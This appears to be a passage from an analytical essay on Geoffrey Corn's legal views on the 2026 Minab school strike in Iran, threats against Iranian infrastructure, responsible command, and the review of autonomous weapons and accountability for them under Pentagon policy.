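Corn replied with Dick Jackson, Chris Jenks and Michael Meier, all of whom had also served as the Army's senior law-of-war adviser. In *In Response to the Letter by International Law Experts*, published by Just Security, they shared the signatories' concern for the law but objected to accusing commanders on so little evidence. For instance, the letter quoted the Iranian Red Crescent's figure of 498 damaged schools, while a report by civil society groups that it cited elsewhere had verified damage to 44. Neither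 source separated American strikes from Israeli ones. The comparison is a fair warning about sources, although a wartime count of verified cases is bound to be too low.

On Minab, the four accepted that someone had probably made a mistake. They argued that a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable, and said that this one "perhaps" was. A commander who orders a long-range strike has to rely on what his staff tells him. The critics had not shown that anyone involved had a reason to distrust the intelligence.

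Gabor Rona, a law professor at Cardozo, had already given one answer to this in *The Iranian School Strike*, three days before the experts' letter appeared. Just Security's *2026 The Iran–Israel–United States Armed Conflict In Focus Syllabus Supplement* (2026) credits the letter to five lawyers, including Rona. He wrote that the attack "almost certainly" violated the duty to take precautions. He doubted that it violated the principle of distinction, since the attackers seem to have believed that the building was military. But a look at the site would have shown a playground and murals, and perhaps children with backpacks.

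Rona's argument is stronger on this point. The duty of precautions requires attackers to look for mistakes even when nothing has made them suspicious. The school was a fixed target on the opening day of a war the United States had chosen to start, so it is hard to believe that nobody had time to examine a recent photograph. Even on Corn's own scale of proof, a label about ten years out of date is weak evidence for attacking a normally civilian building.

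It is harder to say whether anyone committed a crime. Corn and his co-authors take recklessness to mean knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and going ahead anyway. They had seen no evidence that anyone involved knew the building might be a school. They also asked which criminal law would apply. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, American military law has no list of war crimes, and the federal War Crimes Act did not seem to them to cover a reckless attack.

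Rona disagrees about the Act, which incorporates Article 27 of the 1907 Hague Regulations. That article requires attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings devoted to religion, art, science or charity, and Rona argues that a school in an Islamic republic counts as such a building. His reading is ingenious, but the article does not mention schools, and courts usually resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

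Akshaya Kumar (2026), the crisis advocacy director at Human Rights Watch, relied instead on international case law in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* She noted that the Yugoslavia tribunal had counted reckless attacks on civilians as wilful ones. She wanted investigators to find out whether the school was on a no-strike list and, if so, why nobody had consulted the list. She also asked them to investigate those above the officers who planned the attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the teams that worked to reduce civilian harm, and she thought such decisions might amount to systemic recklessness.

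American military lawyers have generally taken a narrower view. In October 2015 an American gunship repeatedly struck a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Corn advised the organisation about the attack. Kumar recounts that the military found some of its personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but declined to call the strikes war crimes, saying the term was typically reserved for intentional acts.

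Kumar also quotes Corn criticising the legal gap that Corn's reply relied on. In 2020, Corn and Rachel VanLandingham had argued that the military should have specific war-crimes offences, because it prosecutes a soldier who kills a prisoner under the same murder provision as one who kills his wife. The reply used the absence of such offences to question the experts' letter and did not mention that Corn wanted to change the law. It also left out dereliction of duty, an existing military offence that can rest on negligence. Just Security's March analysis described dereliction as the most realistic charge, provided investigators could trace the failure to a particular person.

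The four had good reason in April to call a finding of recklessness premature, though the letter had made its own remark about war crimes conditional on further evidence. They conceded that a case might exist if an investigation showed that someone had ignored doubts about the target. In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike, on a sports complex in Lamerd. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). The mission attributed the Minab strike to a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), though sympathetic, thought in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case.

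By late November, press reports citing American officials blamed ignored warnings as well as old intelligence, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Pentagon had still not released its findings. If the warnings concerned this building and reached the people who planned or approved the strike, they would be the kind of evidence Corn and his co-authors had asked for.

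The role of artificial intelligence is also unsettled. Just Security reported in March that investigators were examining whether an AI-assisted mapping tool had repeated the outdated label, although officials considered that unlikely. The press reports that Newsweek described in November also blamed over-reliance on AI. Rona wrote only of "indications" that AI had helped select the school, but ended his article by warning about over-reliance on it. The old entry in the intelligence database is a much better established cause. Corn and his co-authors did not discuss AI.

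### Threats to bridges and power plants

Corn was far less cautious about President Trump's threats. In April 2026 Trump said the United States would "knock out every single Power Plant, and every single Bridge, in Iran" if its leaders refused a deal. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* records that Trump had earlier warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight".

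Corn responded in The Dispatch, an American political magazine, that the threats created serious problems for American military personnel, gave up the moral high ground to the Iranian regime, and cast doubt on the legitimacy of later American operations. His argument is summarized in *Trump administration threats against Iranian infrastructure pose serious risks*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (CERL), where he sits on the advisory council. He also told newspapers that an order to attack all of Iran's bridges and power plants would be illegal. CERL's *US commanders would be in 'untenable position'* takes its title from his description of the position of commanders who would have to choose between disobeying the president and breaking the law.

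Other military commentators focused more on the targets that American forces could lawfully hit. According to the Jewish news agency JNS, retired Air Force general Thomas Trask told a JINSA webinar that it was "easy to make the legal case" for striking a power plant. His example was a plant in North Carolina that supplies both a city and a large Army base. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran's electrical grid* (2026) adds the humanitarian argument that cutting power to the crowded districts where Iranian forces were launching drones and missiles might hamper those forces with less danger to civilians than bombing the launch sites.

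Corn accepts that some power plants are lawful targets, as he and his co-authors had said in their reply about Minab. He objects to the words "every single". Whoever gives an order to destroy them all has decided before any commander has considered what each plant does for the enemy's forces, or which hospitals and water pumps depend on it. He could therefore condemn the threat at once, but he wanted the facts of the Minab strike before judging the officers behind it.

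The ceasefire collapsed, and by late July American strikes had hit Iranian bridges, railways and energy sites, Just Security reported. At least some of the infrastructure the two sides attacked had military significance, but all of it also served civilians.

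## Responsible command and autonomous weapons

### Responsible command and command responsibility

Corn has also written about responsible command, which concerns commanders' duties long before any attack. It requires that fighters serve under a commander who trains, directs and disciplines them so that they obey the law. This is one of the conditions for being a lawful combatant, someone who may take part in a war without committing a crime and who becomes a prisoner of war if captured. The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 already required a militia to be led by "a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of Additional Protocol I extends the requirement to all armed forces and adds a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict.

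In *Contemplating the true nature of the notion of “responsibility” in responsible command* (2014, published online in May 2015), Corn complained that scholars had hardly asked what makes a command responsible. In his view, commanders must carry out every task, including training and maintenance, in a way that serves the law, rather than treat responsibility as a separate task. The Japanese troops who captured Nanking obeyed orders and fought effectively, but their atrocities there rule them out as a model of responsible command.

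Corn has little faith in classroom lessons or threats of punishment. A soldier in mortal danger thinks about the next minute rather than a possible court-martial. He thinks commanders should therefore build legal decisions into the exercises in which soldiers learn to fight, until obeying the law becomes partly instinctive. A platoon that practises clearing houses, for instance, should sometimes find a family inside. Corn adds that the law protects the soldiers themselves, because those who have killed within known limits can live with it more easily afterwards.

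He is less convincing when he argues that obeying the law almost always brings strategic success. His main examples of failure are German and Japanese units of the Second World War, but their countries lost for many other reasons, and the Soviet army won despite committing atrocities on a large scale.

The doctrine of command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if he knew of them or should have foreseen them and failed to prevent or punish them. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), called it a "corollary" of responsible command. Commanders have a legal duty to control their troops, and the doctrine punishes them if they neglect that duty and crimes follow.

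The leading case is *In re Yamashita*. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's forces in the Philippines while his troops killed thousands of civilians. An American military commission sentenced him to death without proof that he had ordered the killings, and he said he had lost contact with the units involved. In 1946 the Supreme Court refused to intervene, reasoning that a commander must take the measures within his power to control his troops. Corn traces the rule that commanders answer for crimes they "should have known" would occur back to this decision. It has been controversial ever since, but he values the incentive it creates. A commander who watches for early signs of abuse and acts on them has done his duty, and he could not have foreseen any later crime.

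### The soldier as an autonomous weapon

That incentive depends on a commander who can influence the people he sends to fight. Corn examined what happens when a commander sends a machine instead, first in a 2014 draft and then in a finished chapter. In the chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) considered weapons whose artificial intelligence would replicate human reasoning, which he did not expect armies to be able to buy in the foreseeable future.

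Corn begins with the soldier, whom he calls an autonomous weapon system. No training can cover every situation, so a soldier in combat has to use his own judgment, and sometimes he will use it badly. The law still allows armies to send him into battle because commanders have trained him and continue to supervise and discipline him.

A field commander decides when to release an autonomous weapon, but he cannot shape how it makes decisions. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier who arrives at the front straight from basic training. He admits that even this comparison is too generous to the weapon, because the soldier begins to absorb his unit's habits on the day he joins it.

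Corn concludes that whether an autonomous weapon complies with the law depends almost entirely on its development and purchase. The legal check before purchase is only a preliminary step for an ordinary rifle or howitzer, because the person who fires it makes the decisions that matter most. Most of those decisions are already built into a truly autonomous weapon.

Corn does not fully resolve the limits of comparing an autonomous weapon to a soldier. He treats the weapon as a soldier when he discusses training and as equipment when he discusses combatant status. But by his own account, the law reserves combat judgments for those whom a commander can discipline. A machine that makes those judgments beyond any commander's influence seems to be what responsible command was meant to exclude.

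The field commander may also have more influence than Corn allows. He chooses when and where to use the weapon, and he can refuse to use it where civilians are likely to be. Like Corn, *Command Responsibility (2021)* starts from the concept of responsible command, but it reaches a different conclusion. It defines meaningful human control as whatever control a commander needs to exercise responsible command, and it notes that commanders do not directly control each engagement by their human troops either.

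Human Rights Watch, one of the critics Corn cites, has long campaigned for a treaty requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. Some governments take "meaningful human control" to mean direct control of everything the weapon does. The truly autonomous weapon Corn describes would fail that test however well it performed. It might also fail the 2021 paper's looser test, since Corn says the field commander must take its judgment on faith.

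### Landmines, the Phalanx and the case against a ban

The law does not always require a weapon to be sophisticated, as two much simpler weapons show. An anti-personnel landmine explodes when someone steps on it and cannot tell a soldier from a child. The Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, cannot tell a lawful target from an unlawful one either, but hardly anything except a missile flies low and very fast towards a warship at sea. Corn argues that this difference in setting explains why many states have banned anti-personnel mines while hardly anyone objects to the Phalanx.

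The contrast supports limits on where an army may use a weapon. Corn accepts such limits but rejects a total ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks a ban would fail because arms makers expect large profits, governments want to avoid casualties among their own troops, and leaders want to respond quickly to new threats. He also repeats his worry that soldiers lose respect for rules that make no military sense, and he thinks a ban on weapons capable of complying with the law would be such a rule.

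The history of landmines only partly supports Corn. Most of the world's states joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, although some of their generals had found them useful, so a ban is not as unrealistic as he suggests. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since withdrawn because they fear Russia.

Corn also warns the military that a weapon unable to distinguish between lawful and unlawful targets has only "illusory" value, however attractive it looks, and that no leader may field it.

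### Three safeguards and a higher standard

Corn proposes three safeguards. The command that wants the weapon should begin by defining its task and purpose, as an officer does when giving orders to a unit. One of Corn's examples is finding and suppressing enemy artillery. A precise definition gives lawyers something to test and lets field commanders know where they may use the weapon. A weapon meant for unpopulated areas needs little ability to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but one meant for a city would need to do so well.

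His next safeguard is a set of national compliance standards that every autonomous weapon must meet before it reaches the troops. The last is a much more demanding weapons review. Article 36, the treaty rule on such reviews, gives little guidance on how to conduct them, and Corn says that very few states have a robust programme. He wants experienced lawyers to conduct the reviews and to learn how the artificial intelligence works instead of relying on the engineers' assurances.

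In Corn's view, an autonomous weapon would have to comply with the same rules as a soldier, but reviewers would need more confidence that it would do so, because the field commander cannot correct the weapon's judgment later and experts can examine software more thoroughly than they can examine a person. He expected that specialists could "debug" the weapon to a degree of certainty impossible with people. His example of a hidden human defect is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who murdered 16 Afghan villagers in 2012.

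This is the weakest step in his argument. Testers can run a program thousands of times under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with a sergeant. But a system that has learned from examples has no list of rules for a lawyer to read, so testers have to infer its behaviour from the cases they try and may miss the one that matters. Unlike the misconduct of a single soldier such as Bales, a software defect will also be present in every copy.

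Corn never says how much confidence is enough, and he leaves the method of validation outside the chapter. In 2012, when he proposed his scale of proof for attacks, he criticised the treaties for a similar omission. There is also a moral objection, because a weapon that passes every test still has no conscience of the kind Corn wants commanders to protect in their soldiers. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare (2026)* argues that "ethical conduct in war cannot be reduced to technical compliance".

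Once a weapon has passed, Corn would let it kill enemy fighters as a first resort, as soldiers may. He concedes that one reason for the soldiers' rule, that hesitating could get them killed, does not apply to a machine. That danger was his main practical objection to Ryan Goodman's proposed duty to capture. He relies instead on the argument that an army needs to keep the initiative. He adds that the weapon should be able to recognise people who are out of the fight, and to offer enemies the chance to surrender when its commander wants that.

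### What the Pentagon requires

Corn relied on the original November 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Both that version and its successor, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Corn incorrectly wrote that the directive required an autonomous weapon itself to be capable of judgment analogous to a human's.

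However, the directive does not require a person in every targeting decision. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, differed only in specifying a "human operator". Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Breaking Defense later reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, mostly because it added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to help with reviews.

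Much of the 2023 directive is consistent with Corn's view. An autonomous weapon normally needs a legal review and approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. It must also undergo realistic testing. This procedure does not apply to Corn's two simple examples. The directive does not cover mines, and it exempts supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack by missiles or other equipment, the usual role of the Phalanx.

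The directive also departs from his belief that development settles almost everything, because it imposes duties that continue long after the purchase. The services must train operators, keep watching for changes in the weapon or its surroundings, and test again when the software changes. Commanders must use the weapon in keeping with its design and testing.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, the office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. The office does not approve weapons, but the directive requires AI in weapons to follow the programme, so these gaps are a poor sign for a scheme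 that relies so heavily on checks before fielding.

The policy may also be about to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary how he would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

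### Procurement responsibility

Corn's most original proposal, which he calls procurement responsibility, is that the threat of prosecution should fall on the official who approved an autonomous weapon if nobody in the field can shape how the weapon makes decisions. The official would be criminally liable if the weapon caused a violation of the law of armed conflict and the approval process had been objectively insufficient to prevent it, even if the official did not know of the defect. Corn expects the threat to make officials cautious, and he wants it to fall on those who decide, not on their engineers or lawyers.

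Suppose an army buys an autonomous drone that hunts mobile rocket launchers. An official approves it for open countryside because the front needs it, even though the testers have warned him that they never tried it on farm machinery. A brigade commander launches the drone in an approved area, where it mistakes a trailer loaded with irrigation pipes for a launcher and kills a family of six.

Under existing doctrine, probably nobody is guilty of a war crime. The brigade commander did not intend to attack civilians, and he had no reason to doubt the weapon. Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no intentions. The official commands neither the drone nor the brigade, and he did not want the family dead, so he is not an accomplice. His country may owe compensation, but that is separate from anyone's guilt.

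Under Corn's proposal, a court would ask whether the official should have foreseen the failure. Farm machinery is common in the countryside and the testers had warned him, so he would be held responsible for the deaths. If the tests had been thorough and the drone had failed in a way no one could have anticipated, he would go free, and there would again be nobody to punish.

A commander who deliberately sends the drone against a village is guilty under either approach, as Corn says in a footnote. A commander who hears about the family that evening and launches the same drone the next morning is harder to judge, because he does not want to kill farmers but now knows about the danger. Corn's text is inconsistent here. In one passage he extends liability to procurement officials "and not only to fielding commanders", but in another he says the responsible level is "not the field or employing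 commander". The first version is better, because only the field commander can stop the second launch.

Corn concedes that procurement officials rarely command anyone and that current doctrine could not support his proposal. In the United States, fielding a new autonomous weapon normally requires approval from two civilian under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an officer whom federal law bars from commanding troops. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this requirement in an emergency. A prosecutor would have to decide which of them was "the official", and each could say that he had relied on the others.

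The standard of fault is also a problem. Under Article 28 of the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about, but civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Corn would therefore hold a civilian who approved a procurement to a stricter standard than the court applies to a civilian with real authority over the people who committed the crimes.

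Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, welcomed the 2014 draft. In *Readings*, Anderson (2014) broadly agreed that confidence in an autonomous weapon has to come from its design and that responsibility should extend back through procurement. But he thought Corn's answers suited machines far more advanced than those expected at the time. He also thought it was not unusual for commanders to depend on systems they cannot check, since a crew below deck fires a missile at coordinates that somebody else supplied and that it cannot verify.

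Anderson's observation raises the question of why the proposal should stop at autonomous weapons. If liability should follow the person whose work decided the outcome, it could also reach the people who maintained the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike. Corn has good reason to single out autonomous weapons, because they take over the decision to attack as well as supplying information for it, but the difference is one of degree.

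### Will commanders want them?

At the end of his chapter, Corn suspected that good commanders would not trust an autonomous weapon they had never trained, even a lawful one. American officers learn mission command, in which a commander explains his intent and trusts subordinates to use their initiative when the plan breaks down. That trust grows from working together. Corn also suspected that opponents of these weapons might be "pleasantly surprised" by the military's lack of enthusiasm.

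The Pentagon's leaders, at least, are enthusiastic about autonomous weapons. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the department took coercive action in early 2026 against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for having it working (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

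This does not prove Corn wrong about field commanders. The order came from the top, and many of the drones the Pentagon wants are cheap machines, much less capable than the reasoning weapon he had in mind. But Hegseth also promised to "fuse procurement with operations" and to let troops and engineers keep adapting the equipment together. If they do, units in the field will help shape how their weapons behave, which Corn thought impossible. The old doctrine of command responsibility would also fit a general who bought the weapons and sent them into battle much better than it fits an under secretary. However, that general would have a strong interest in finding his own purchases lawful.
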